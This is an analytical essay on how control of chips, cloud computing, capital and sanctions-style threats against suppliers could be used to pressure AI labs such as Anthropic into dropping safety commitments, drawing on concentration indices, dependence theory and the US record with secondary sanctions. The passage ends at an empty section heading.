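# How control of chips, cloud computing and capital can be used to coerce AI labs at home

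## What AI labs depend on and what they promise

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable current AI models. It rents or buys most of its computing power from a few other companies and raises money from some of them. Anyone who controls or can threaten those companies can press the lab to change its conduct, including the limits it has set on its models to prevent harm.

The United States government's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, raised three questions that recur throughout this subject. The first is who can coerce a lab, meaning get it to act by threatening that, if it refuses, it will be left worse off than it is entitled to be. The second is how the threat reaches the lab, since the party making it may have no dealings with the lab. The third is what would let a lab keep a promise that someone powerful wants it to drop. Answering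 these questions requires knowing what a lab buys, from whom, and how quickly it could buy elsewhere.

### From chip to customer

AI labs need compute more than anything else. This is the processing power, supplied by specialised chips in data centres, that trains models and runs them for customers. Nvidia is the leading chip designer, AMD competes with it, and Broadcom designs chips jointly with large data-centre operators such as Google, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). Designing a chip takes about three years, according to a rule of thumb in *The Chip Insider® AI semiconductors HBM Memory market*, a newsletter from the semiconductor research firm TechInsights. A lab that lost access to Nvidia's chips would therefore have to switch to another design already in production and adapt its software to it, because commissioning a substitute would take too long.

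Chip designers send their designs to a fabrication plant, or fab, and for the most advanced chips the fab nearly always belongs to TSMC of Taiwan. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Once a fab has room for an order, the chips take about three months to make. TechInsights estimates that a new fab takes about five years to go from concept to volume production. TSMC can move faster when it expands its existing operations. According to 张's *台积电法说会*, TSMC announced an extra plant in Tainan on its earnings call for the third quarter of 2026 and expects it to reach volume production in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. But TSMC is an incumbent with customers waiting and already had expansion plans in Tainan, so a newcomer should expect to take closer to five years.

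AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Advanced packaging then joins the memory and processor into one accelerator. According to the economist Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*, TSMC also does about nine tenths of this packaging. Chip companies can get some of it elsewhere. In July 2026, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that Nvidia and other chip companies were still short of supply, and that the overflow was going to other foundries and assembly firms.

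Memory chips are in short supply. A new memory plant costs $15–20 billion and typically takes several years to start working, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Intel's chief executive saw no relief before 2028, according to a companion CSIS piece, *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030, according to Ganglani (2026), *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. SK Hynix profits from scarce memory, so its forecast perhaps deserves less weight. But even 2028 is a long wait for a lab that needs chips this year.

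Finished accelerators go into servers in a data centre, which a cloud company may own or lease from a developer. Construction can be quick where a building and a power supply already exist. Elon Musk's lab xAI said it put together its first cluster in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, inside a disused factory. Electricity more often delays a project. According to Akimitsu, a new American power plant typically waits about five years to connect to the grid, up from under two years in 2008, and a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build. These waits apply to generators and lines, and a data centre can avoid them if it finds a spare connection or makes its own power on site.

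Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the largest clouds and are Anthropic's three main cloud suppliers. Newer sellers include SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda. How fast a lab can change clouds depends partly on its software. Anthropic wrote in its October 2026 prospectus that its system for spreading work across Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips took "years of significant investment to build" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Without such a system, a lab has to rewrite a good deal of code before it can shift a job to another supplier's machines.

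Either lab still has to find a supplier with spare machines. Anthropic did so in 2026. It made a profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the change to $5 billion of compute bought on short terms. So a lab can find replacement capacity at short notice, at least if it has that much money and no government is warning sellers away from it.

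At the end of the supply chain, the lab sells access to its model, either directly or through a cloud company's marketplace. Unhappy customers can easily switch to one of several other labs, which puts the lab in a weaker position. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that business customers who pay by usage bring in roughly 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and much of the company's revenue comes under contracts that let the customer cut back or leave with little or no notice. The lab has far fewer clouds to choose from, and the clouds rely on more or less one manufacturer for the newest chips.

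Akimitsu separates two ways a supplier can hurt a buyer: charging more and not delivering. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises that cost by about θ percent. Gallium, a metal that some chips need, makes up a negligible share of their cost. Doubling its price would barely change the cost of those chips, but they couldn't be made without it. Akimitsu therefore concludes that the danger far up the supply chain is losing an input altogether.

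The conclusion does not apply to a lab's cloud bill, because the share is large there. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion. If its suppliers had charged 10 percent more for the same machines, the extra $560 million would have cut that quarter's profit by more than half. A cloud company can therefore put real pressure on a lab by raising prices, without cutting off its service.

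### Why labs need other people's money

A lab pays to train a model before anyone knows what it will be worth, and then pays again to train the next one. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent roughly two dollars on computing power and the facilities around it for every dollar it earned, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, so it needed outside money to cover the difference. A year later, these costs had fallen to 55 percent of revenue, which had grown to $16.3 billion for the half-year. This could suggest that the need for outside money was passing.

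A lab has to reserve machines years ahead to be sure of getting them, and it owes much of the money whether or not it uses them. Kahn put Anthropic's commitments at up to $750 billion, including chip leases, and Rijo took a figure of $895.4 billion from the amended filing that followed about a week later. Published totals differ a good deal depending on what each writer includes. The larger sum equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $17.0 billion a quarter. Some of the contracts run for as long as twenty years, so the comparison is less alarming than it looks. Still, as of June 2026 Anthropic's customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. If sales slow, the lab has to raise the rest from investors and lenders.

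Few companies can invest on this scale, and several of those that can already sell compute. These cloud companies have reasons to invest that a pension fund would not have. The lab spends part of the money renting their machines, they get a popular model to sell to their own customers, and they have a stake in the lab's success in case their own models fall behind. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic while also supplying it, buying its models and building competing ones, as Forlini describes.

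Overlapping roles like those around Anthropic are common in the AI industry. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. The resulting network has about 9,700 organisations, many of them in several roles at once. One entry lists OpenAI as selling its models through Google's cloud, though Google trains rival models. The paper also describes loops in which one company invests in a second, the second in a third, and the third in the first, as a possible sign of concentration or inflated values. The map leaves out private deals, and it is densest around the big model makers because the search began with them. It is good evidence that overlapping roles are common, but weaker evidence of how much any one tie matters.

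Each role gives the larger company a different kind of leverage over the lab. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" when computing capacity is short, and that they could learn things about its business that would help them compete. A distributor can make a model harder for customers to find or buy. An investor can decline to join the next funding round. But an investor that damages the lab also reduces the value of its own shares, and a supplier that does so loses a very large customer, so these companies have reason not to use their leverage lightly.

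Owning shares in a lab does not always bring a vote. One class of Anthropic's stock normally has no voting rights, and its holders are "primarily strategic business partners", according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of the board. A cloud company that holds only this non-voting stock cannot vote a safety policy away, but it can still be slow to deliver machines.

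### What labs promise, and who can take it back

A safety commitment is a lab's stated limit on how it builds, releases or uses its models, adopted to prevent harm. The three main kinds differ in who can undo them.

Some promises restrict what customers may do. For example, Anthropic has refused to let customers use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, the two limits at the centre of its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. A lab can drop a limit like this by editing its usage policy, or waive it for a single buyer in that buyer's contract. The buyer can't revoke the limit itself, but a big enough buyer can refuse to sign until the lab drops or waives it.

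Other commitments set conditions that a model must meet before the lab trains it further or releases it. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models' dangerous abilities outpaced its safeguards. It has rewritten the policy several times since, which shows that the company can revoke it. Under the October 2024 version, the board approves changes after consulting the trust that elects most of the directors. The directors therefore hold the power to change the policy, and whoever chooses them holds it indirectly.

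Labs also promise to let outsiders test their models. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give the US government's AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after their release. No federal law required this. A lab can withdraw from such an arrangement, or comply in form but hand the model over too late for the tests to affect anything. The government can also undo the arrangement by cutting the testers' budget or changing what they look for. In 2025 it renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a new brief.

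A lab's managers or directors can drop any of these commitments, usually without asking anyone outside the company. Someone who wants a commitment dropped therefore only has to make keeping it worse for the lab than breaking it, without changing a law or winning a lawsuit. Each of the three kinds of commitment has different opponents. Limits on use annoy customers who want the forbidden use, and a government may be one of them. Access for testing costs little money, and its most likely opponents are people inside the lab who want secrecy and officials who would prefer not to have the results. A condition on release can delay a product and its revenue for months while payments for reserved compute keep falling due, so suppliers and investors have more reason to resent it than the other two.

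## When a supplier becomes a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a point in a supply network that many buyers depend on and few can replace quickly enough. The time limit matters because a buyer with enough years and money can replate almost anything. If a supplier objects to a lab's safety commitment, it has little leverage when the lab can replace it within a week, but the lab has to take the objection seriously when a replacement would take two years.

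A supplier becomes a chokepoint when its customers need what it sells and cannot quickly get it elsewhere. A large market share is not enough. A firm with 60 percent of a market has little hold over its customers if rivals have idle capacity and the customers can switch over a weekend. Selling something essential is not enough either. A data centre stops without electricity, but many generators feed the American grid, and none of them can shut down a lab by refusing to sell. The company that owns the only power line to a particular site has more leverage.

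Gallium is cheap and abundant, but it is still a chokepoint because China makes about 99 percent of the world's primary supply. According to Akimitsu, existing bauxite and zinc processing elsewhere could yield five times current production, but the plants lack the equipment to recover the metal. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply. Other countries could build recovery plants, but not in time for buyers who needed gallium that year.

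A supplier can also use its position to charge monopoly prices, which is different from coercion. A cloud company that charges a lab 10 percent more because it can get away with it wants money, and it keeps selling to the lab. If the company offers to drop the surcharge in return for the early release of a model, it is using its position to change the lab's conduct.

*Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, distinguishes exposure from strategic importance. It judges exposure by the concentration of supply, the available substitutes, the cost of switching and the time a replacement would take. Cloud computing in Britain scores high on exposure. Fewer than 1 percent of customers switch provider each year. Some may stay because they are content, but 59 percent of organisations name the difficulty and expense of switching as their top concern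 about the market.

### How dependence becomes power

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a country can turn lopsided trade into political power. In Akimitsu's summary, a large state steers trade towards smaller partners and then exploits the dependence this creates. *International Power* (2025), an economics working paper, gives a formula for this. The coercer's expected leverage is its share of the target's imports, averaged across sectors. The average weights each sector inversely by its trade elasticity, a measure of how readily buyers switch when prices change, so a 40 percent share counts for twice as much where the elasticity is 2 as where it is 4. Because the target can threaten to retaliate, the coercer's advantage depends on how unequal the two threats are.

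The sociologist Emerson (1962) reached a similar idea in *Power-Dependence Relations* by studying small groups. He defined A's dependence on B by how much A wants what B can provide and how hard it is for A to get it elsewhere. B's power over A is the amount of resistance from A that B could overcome, and Emerson set it equal to A's dependence on B. Power therefore belongs to a relationship, so a claim that Nvidia is powerful is incomplete unless it specifies over whom.

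The two parties usually depend on each other, and Emerson called the difference between their powers the power advantage. Even when they are equally dependent, each still has power over the other. If a split would ruin both a lab and a cloud company, for example, each can extract a good deal from the other.

Emerson listed four ways in which a lopsided relationship can become more equal. A lab could learn to want less of what the supplier sells, for instance by training smaller models; find other suppliers; become a customer that the supplier would hate to lose; or join with other buyers so that the supplier has nowhere else to sell. He also described a way of coping that leaves the imbalance in place, in which the weaker party changes its own values until giving in no longer hurts. A lab that rewrites a safety policy to suit a supplier has done this, and it remains just as exposed to the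 next demand. Emerson did not specify how the desire for a good and the availability of alternatives combine, so his theory predicts the direction of an effect but not its size.

Most of Emerson's examples involve people who deal with each other directly. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Farrell and Newman explain how states coerce parties they may hardly trade with. Their explanation begins with the shape of networks. New members tend to connect to whoever already has many connections, and a service often becomes more useful as more people use it. Over time, a few hubs come to carry most of the traffic, and a user who dislikes a hub gains little by being the only one to leave.

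A government that controls a hub can read what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut someone out, which they call the chokepoint effect. They distinguish these effects from market power, which comes from the size of a country's economy, and from one country's reliance on another for a particular good. Their argument does not cover commodities with many sellers and no shared infrastructure.

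SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments, is their main example of both effects. In the 1970s First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, was developing its own messaging system. European banks and American competitors worried about depending on it, so a group of them built SWIFT as a cooperative. It had about 500 users in 1977 and some 11,000 by 2016. The banks avoided depending on one rival, but nearly all of them came to depend on SWIFT, which the United States and its allies later used to watch and exclude their adversaries.

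Farrell and Newman argue that a state can use a hub against other countries only if it has legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give the hub orders. For the internet, the United States had only some of these institutions. About 97 percent of intercontinental traffic runs through roughly 300 cables, and American companies dominate much of the rest of the network, so the government could compel them to hand over information. But it lacked the legal and regulatory institutions to order them to cut another country off.

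Farrell and Newman write about states, but Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which any "actor" can exploit its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. That definition covers a cloud company, as well as a government dealing with a company in its own country. A cloud company hosting a lab's work might also benefit from a modest panopticon effect, because it can see how many machines the lab is using and when.

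*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models this kind of leverage mathematically. In the model, a hegemon is a dominant country that can coordinate threats across many separate economic relationships. An ordinary lender or supplier can threaten only to end its own dealings with a target, but the hegemon can arrange for several of them to cut off the target at once. It uses this larger threat to demand costly actions, such as paying higher prices or restricting imports.

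Maggiori (2026) defines micro-power as the most costly set of actions the hegemon can demand before the target refuses. In simplified terms, suppose a company is worth V if it keeps its relationships and W if it refuses and the hegemon carries out the threat. The company will then accept any demand that costs it up to V − W. Adding a second supplier to the threat lowers W, so the hegemon can demand more.

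One example is ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines, buys from American suppliers and sells to Chinese chipmakers. The US government wants the Chinese sales to stop, and it can threaten to impose the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Although ASML has no competitor in its market, the US government can put pressure on it because it depends on American suppliers that the government can command.

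Maggiori also describes macro-power, which comes from the gap between what a company loses by taking an action and what the hegemon gains from it. The same gap can exist at home. A cloud company might lose little by delivering one lab's machines six months late, while an official who wanted that lab to change course could value the delay highly. But the model assumes that the hegemon can coordinate its threats, so it cannot show that a particular government has the authority or discipline to do so.

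### Measuring how few suppliers there are

Akimitsu measured each layer of the AI supply chain on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which American antitrust agencies use to review mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of each seller's percentage share of the market. A market with one seller scores 10,000, and a market with ten equal sellers scores 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized sellers that would produce it. The agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, which corresponds to between five and six equal sellers. Hirschman first proposed the sum of squares in 1945, the year he published his argument about trade and power.

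| Layer | Largest share | Index | Equivalent number of equal sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Most advanced lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

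These values are as of July 2026, but most of the underlying market shares are for 2025. Akimitsu took the chip and cloud shares largely from commercial market trackers, published the data and code, and graded each figure by how directly it had been measured. Where a source groups small sellers together, he does not square their combined share. This can make a score too low but not too high.

Fewer firms compete at each step back from the cloud towards the machines that print chips. The exact scores are less reliable than this pattern. The packaging score is just 90 squared, and the lithography score follows from ASML being the only supplier, so a reader who knows the market shares learns nothing more from the index. TSMC's share can also change, since other firms were already taking its overflow in 2026.

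The cloud score is the weakest of the scores for judging a lab's position. It uses revenue from all cloud services as a proxy for installed computing capacity, but a lab that needs tens of thousands of AI chips cannot get them from every company that rents out servers. The score also depends on how the market is defined. Sim and colleagues report that Amazon and Microsoft take 70 to 80 percent of cloud revenue in Britain. If they split it evenly, those two firms would contribute between 2,450 and 3,200 to a British index, about twice Akimitsu's figure for the whole market. Akimitsu acknowledges that his broad definition of the cloud market lowers its score.

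The index also treats companies as independent of one another. If one authority could direct the three largest cloud companies together, they would count as a single seller with 63 percent of the market, which alone would add 3,969 to the index. The cloud market would then look almost as concentrated as the market for high-bandwidth memory, even without any mergers or customers switching providers.

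Counting links between organisations gives different results from counting sales. Cen and colleagues extracted a network from public documents up to October 2026. After they removed rarely mentioned names and unclear ties, it had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. They checked 50 randomly chosen relationships by hand. Forty-five were right in every field, one had the wrong status, and four could not be checked because their sources were no longer available. They then applied SpringRank to the supply links to score how far upstream each organisation sits. TSMC scored highest, ahead of several companies that sell chips or rent out computing power.

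Some organisations bridge different clusters of the network. Among links that concern computing hardware, Nvidia has 165 neighbours outside its own cluster, followed by AMD with 48 and TSMC with 27. ASML is not in the top ten because it has few links, as it sells to only a handful of chipmakers. Yet nobody can print the most advanced chips without it. Counting links can therefore understate the importance of a supplier that cannot be replaced.

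Cen and colleagues also compute a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, but they base it on each organisation's share of recorded relationships. Computing hardware is the most concentrated part of their network, at 0.054, or 540 on the scale that runs to 10,000. That would be a very low score for a market, but it does not contradict Akimitsu's 8,100 for packaging, because a small deal and an enormous contract can each count as one relationship. Cen and colleagues say that weighting companies by revenue would probably give a higher result.

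### What losing a supplier would cost

Market figures do not show how badly a particular lab would suffer. In an example with invented numbers, a lab buys 40 percent of its compute from one cloud company, 40 percent from a second and 20 percent from a third. Its elasticity of substitution is 3, which means that if one supplier's price rises by 1 percent relative to another's, the lab's purchases from it fall by about 3 percent relative to purchases from the other. The suppliers are good but imperfect substitutes, perhaps because one has chips that suit training while another's are better at serving customers.

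Economists often describe such a case with a constant-elasticity formula. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the amounts bought, C the effective compute they yield together, and a₁, a₂ and a₃ weights for how useful each supplier is. With an elasticity of 3,

C^(2/3) = a₁x₁^(2/3) + a₂x₂^(2/3) + a₃x₃^(2/3).

If the lab has spread its budget as well as it can, each term's share of the sum equals that supplier's share of spending. If a supplier with share s withdraws and the lab cannot buy more elsewhere, the sum falls to 1 − s, and C to (1 − s)^(3/2), of its old value. If the lab can instead respend the money at unchanged prices, it increases every remaining purchase by a factor of 1/(1 − s), so C falls only to (1 − s)^(3/2) / (1 − s) = (1 − s)^(1/2) of its old value.

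| Supplier lost | Loss if the lab can respend its budget | Loss if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| The small one (20%) | 11% | 28% |
| One large one (40%) | 23% | 54% |
| Both large ones (80%) | 55% | 91% |

The difference between the two columns is what the lab gains from having time to adapt. The right-hand column describes its position in the first weeks after a cut-off. It moves towards the left-hand column as it signs new contracts and adapts its software, provided that someone has machines to sell. To replace one large supplier, the lab needs the other two to increase their sales to it by two thirds, and to replace both large suppliers, it needs the small one to sell it five times as much as before. In a shortage, the lab may remain in the right-hand column for a long time.

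A party that controls both large suppliers has more leverage than either supplier alone, whichever column applies. With respending, the joint loss of 55 percent also exceeds the sum of two separate losses of 23 percent, because each supplier is the lab's main alternative to the other. When only one withdraws, the lab can shift spending to the other and reduce its loss. A party that controls both can block that shift, which is the advantage that Clayton and colleagues give their hegemon.

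Without respending, losing either supplier alone would cut the lab's compute by 54 percent, and losing both would cut it by 91 percent. The joint loss is smaller than the two separate losses combined, which would exceed all the compute the lab has. Losing the first supplier therefore does most of the damage. Still, a lab might keep its main product running on 46 percent of its compute but could hardly do so on 9 percent.

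The same three economists add in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026) that features that make a network efficient, such as specialisation and scale, also make the alternatives to it poor. They estimate that power rises disproportionately as the hegemon approaches control of the whole supply of an input. The left-hand column shows the same pattern. Losing the first 20 percent of supply removes 11 percent of the lab's original effective compute, while losing the last 20 percent removes the remaining 45 percent. Clayton and colleagues conclude that modest diversification in key inputs would add much security. For the lab, the small third supplier is worth far more in a crisis than its share of spending suggests.

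These results depend on the elasticity. If the suppliers were perfect substitutes, a lab that lost one could make up the whole loss by respending, and a lab unable to respend would lose exactly the 40 percent it had been buying from that supplier. At an elasticity of 1.5, a lab would lose 64 percent of its effective compute even after respending. Nobody has published a good estimate of the elasticity for a real lab, and it surely differs between training a new model and answering customers' questions.

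The analysis so far treats the three clouds as separate. If all three fill their data centres with chips that TSMC makes and packages, they share a common upstream dependency, meaning a single supplier that several apparently separate suppliers rely on. The lab's own supplier index would still be 3,600, equivalent to nearly three equal sellers, even though there would be only one supplier a layer up. Spreading work across several chip designs helps if one designer refuses to sell, but not if there is trouble at the factory that makes them all.

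An upstream cut-off takes effect more slowly than the closing of a cloud account, which can take away working machines the same day. If TSMC stops shipping, the chips a lab has already installed keep working, so the lab first loses the ability to expand and to get the next generation of chips.

### When someone can use the power

A sceptic could accept every number above and still deny that it shows any usable power. Concentration measures how few sellers there are, not whether any of them may lawfully refuse a customer, could afford to, or would be believed if it threatened to. Akimitsu accepts a version of this argument about prices, acknowledging that a seller with a high market share may be unable to raise them if new firms can enter easily or if the buyer is also powerful.

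The point about legal authority is strong, and it changes which layers deserve attention, because the most concentrated steps are in Taiwan and the Netherlands, where an American official cannot simply issue an order. Cen and colleagues' map of who supplies whom places US federal agencies and the US military near the downstream end, among the buyers. That position gives no reason to expect that they could pressure a cloud company. Their power over it would have to come from statutes, contracts, or the company's wish to stay on good terms with them.

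The upstream layers are also hard to use against a single lab. If TSMC cut its output, every lab would suffer. Hurting only one would require following the chips through the designers and cloud companies and getting each of them to withhold chips from that lab. A cloud company, by contrast, knows its customers by name. Several American cloud companies under one authority may therefore be more useful for pressuring a single lab than a perfect monopoly abroad, even though the concentration index for cloud falls below the official threshold for high concentration.

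The sceptic is also right that whoever holds a chokepoint bears losses from using it. A supplier's leverage depends on how much harm it can do by withdrawing and how much it would lose by doing so. The loss from dropping a large lab varies with the market. When chips are scarce, the supplier can rent the same machines to someone else within days, while the lab cannot find others. A shortage therefore makes the lab more dependent on the supplier and the supplier less dependent on the lab, and a glut does the reverse. If a government gets a cloud company to withdraw, the company bears most of the commercial loss. The government therefore has less to lose from the threat than the company would if it acted alone, but the company still decides whether to go along.

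It is harder to judge what the lab will believe. A lab could easily believe a threat to delay its next delivery, but would find it hard to believe a threat to stop all advanced chip production, because that would ruin the party making the threat along with everyone else. The lab also has to believe that giving in will end the matter. If it expects a fresh demand next quarter, it gains very little by conceding. Clayton and colleagues find that a hegemon can gain by committing itself to limit its coercion, because otherwise countries that fear coercion will insulate themselves and reduce the hegemon's power. A government or a cloud company with a reputation for cutting customers off could face the same reaction from every other lab.

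There is good evidence that this kind of power declines over time. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of Western controls on technology for the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, found that the list of banned goods kept growing, enforcement weakened and partners broke ranks. In one case, a Japanese and a Norwegian firm sold the Soviets machinery for milling quieter submarine propellers. Huawei, the Chinese company that Washington cut off from American chips, later recovered by developing its own technology and new products.

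Those targets had states behind them and years to adapt. In 1978 the official who ran the Pentagon's export controls estimated that restrictions on Soviet electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Soviet Union remained a military rival throughout, but an AI lab that fell even one year behind could lose much of its revenue to competitors.

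## Secondary sanctions: making third parties do the pressing

Governments have long put pressure on foreign countries through the banks and companies that deal with them, so most of the evidence on this kind of pressure comes from sanctions. A primary sanction bans those under the sanctioning government's jurisdiction from dealing with a target. A secondary sanction is a penalty threatened against third parties who deal with the target but are not covered by the ban.

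The United States has used both primary and secondary sanctions against Iran. In 1995 President Clinton barred Americans from investing in Iran's petroleum industry, and two months later he extended the ban to nearly all other new investment there. In 2010 Congress passed a law that principally targeted foreign companies, as Modzelewski explained in *US Tightens Sanctions Against Iran* (2010). A Texan oil company that invested in Iran after 1995 broke American law. A Dubai bank that handled payments for a blacklisted Iranian bank after 2010 might have broken no law that applied to it, but it could lose its accounts with American banks.

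Lawyers disagree about where primary sanctions end and secondary sanctions begin. Fadavi Ardekani (2020), of the French bank BNP Paribas, noted that many would call a sanction primary if it requires some connection to the United States and secondary if it does not. A dollar payment between two foreigners usually has such a connection because it passes through an American bank. A foreign bank that avoids dollar payments may therefore fear both kinds of sanction.

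### How the threat reaches the target

The 2010 law worked through correspondent accounts, which a bank holds at a foreign bank to make and receive payments in that country's currency. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago gives the example of a Belarusian fertiliser company that sells to a customer in Azerbaijan for dollars. JPMorgan takes the money from the Azerbaijani bank's account, Citibank adds it to the Belarusian bank's account, and the two American banks settle through the Federal Reserve. If Citibank closes the account, the Belarusian bank has to find a longer and costlier route for every dollar payment, whatever the customer is buying.

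The US government began by naming Iranian banks that it linked to weapons programmes or terrorism. Congress then gave the Treasury 90 days to write rules that would close or restrict the American correspondent accounts of foreign banks that kept serving sanctioned customers, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2010). To find those banks, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, issued a rule requiring American banks to ask specified foreign banks about their Iranian ties when FinCEN requested it, and to report the answers. A foreign bank that received such an inquiry knew that the US government was looking at it, and could avoid the penalty by closing its Iranian accounts.

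Many banks did so. On 31 July 2012 the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, punished two that had not, Bank of Kunlun in China and Elaf Islamic Bank in Iraq. It removed Elaf from its sanctions list less than ten months later. According to an annotated version of its guidance, *OFAC iran FAQ 207*, these were still the only two banks it had punished this way by December 2020.

President Biden used a similar threat against banks serving Russia's war economy. His order of 22 December 2023, *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to the Russian Federation's Harmful Activities* (2023), covers any foreign financial institution that carries out a "significant transaction" involving Russia's military-industrial base. The Treasury can close such a bank's correspondent accounts or freeze all its property in the United States, without warning the bank or showing that it knew of the connection. Orrick's *US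 Authorizes Sanctions on Foreign Financial Institutions That Support Russia Industrial Base* (2024) describes the lack of a knowledge requirement as a departure from other secondary sanctions.

Tandon (2023) reported that when the order came out, Deputy Treasury Secretary Wally Adeyemo said the major banks in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates had largely avoided trouble already, and that the new measures would target smaller ones. Two months later, the Treasury had not punished any foreign bank under the order. Adeyemo nevertheless told reporters that the order was "putting sand in the gears" of Russia's payments, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint.

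### When a third party gives in

A bank deciding whether to drop a customer has to compare a possible loss with a fairly certain income. Let p be the chance, as the bank sees it, that the government will punish it for keeping the customer. Let G be what it would lose in that case, and M what it earns from the customer. The bank complies with the threat when

p × G > M.

Suppose the bank would lose 10 if punished (G) and the customer is worth 1 to it (M). The bank drops the customer if it puts the chance of punishment above 10 percent. If M is 6, the threshold rises to 60 percent. A bank that sees a 30 percent chance of punishment expects to lose 3 by keeping the customer, so it gives in when the customer is worth 1 and holds out when the customer is worth 6. The formula leaves out risk aversion, which would make the bank give in sooner, and any cost of breaking the contract, which would make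 it hold out longer.

Evidence from trade fits this fairly well. *To Comply or Not to Comply* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) used shipping records from major neutral countries to study how companies there responded to the sanctions on Russia. Companies that exported more to the sanctioning countries, and so had more to lose, complied more. Overall, though, the neutral countries' own companies increased their sales of banned products to Russia, because Western competitors had left and the sales were profitable.

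The target of sanctions can make it more profitable for third parties to keep trading with it. Russia did this by selling oil to India at a discount, and India bought far more of it than before the war (*Bystander on the Fence*, 2026). The United States responded in 2025 with tariffs on Indian goods. *Why Europe Must Develop Extraterritorial Sanctions* (Hilgenstock, 2025) cites an estimate that Indian companies had saved at least $17 billion on Russian oil since early 2022, and puts the possible cost of a 25 percent tariff at more than $22 billion a year. On those figures, India had more to lose from the tariff than from giving up the discount, but at first it kept buying. This may be partly because refineries kept the savings while other exporters faced the tariff. American importers would also have paid part of the tariff, so $22 billion probably overstates India's loss.

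A large G can also come with a small p. Losing access to dollars would be a disaster for a major Chinese bank, but punishing one would leave many American companies unable to pay their Chinese suppliers. In *Why haven't sanctions stopped Russia*, in the Deccan Herald, former Treasury official Edward Fishman said that many companies had defied such threats, and asked whether Washington really wanted to strain its relations with China or the Emirates. Small banks are easier to punish, but some do no business in the United States, so they have almost nothing to lose there.

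### Cutting more than the rule requires

Third parties often overcomply, cutting more ties with a target than the rule requires. The inequality explains why. Suppose the 2023 order covers only a tenth of a bank's business with Russia. The bank drops that tenth and keeps the rest, which earns it 0.9. If its lawyers still see a 9 percent chance that officials will object to something in the remainder, the expected loss is also 0.9, and the bank gains nothing by staying. With 50 at stake instead of 10, any chance above 1.8 percent would give it reason to leave Russia altogether.

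The order's wording made it hard to get the chance that low. Orrick lists some of the factors officials weigh when deciding whether a transaction is "significant", such as its size, its frequency and how much managers knew. No fixed sum is low enough to keep a bank safe, according to Mondaq's *Secondary OFAC Sanctions*. In June 2024 OFAC widened its definition of the military-industrial base to include everyone it had blocked under the main Russia order, as Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Sanctions Gazprombank, Continues to Target Russian Financial Sector* explains. A bank's lawyers also have their own reasons for caution, since they will be blamed if a payment brings a penalty and will probably get no credit for keeping an innocent customer.

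The order did not explicitly target energy, and American officials wanted Russian oil to keep flowing so that petrol prices would not jump in an election year. Yet it disrupted some Turkish payments for Russian crude, seven sources told Reuters in February 2024 (Daily Sabah, 2024). Chinese banks began asking for written confirmation that payments had no link to Russia's armed forces. Some stopped handling Russian payments entirely, and even yuan payments for purely civilian goods reportedly ran into trouble (Astrov, Teti and colleagues, *Monitoring the Impact of Sanctions on the Russian Economy*, 2024).

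Companies also react to rules that do not exist yet. *Risk of Sanctions*, a working paper from the SAFE institute in Frankfurt, estimates that trade with Russia in sanctioned goods fell many months before the sanctions covered them. It also finds that trade fell in a wide range of goods that were never sanctioned but looked as if they might be. These companies mostly feared bans by the sanctioning countries themselves, so the result is evidence about the effects of uncertainty in general more than about secondary sanctions.

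### What happened to payments and trade

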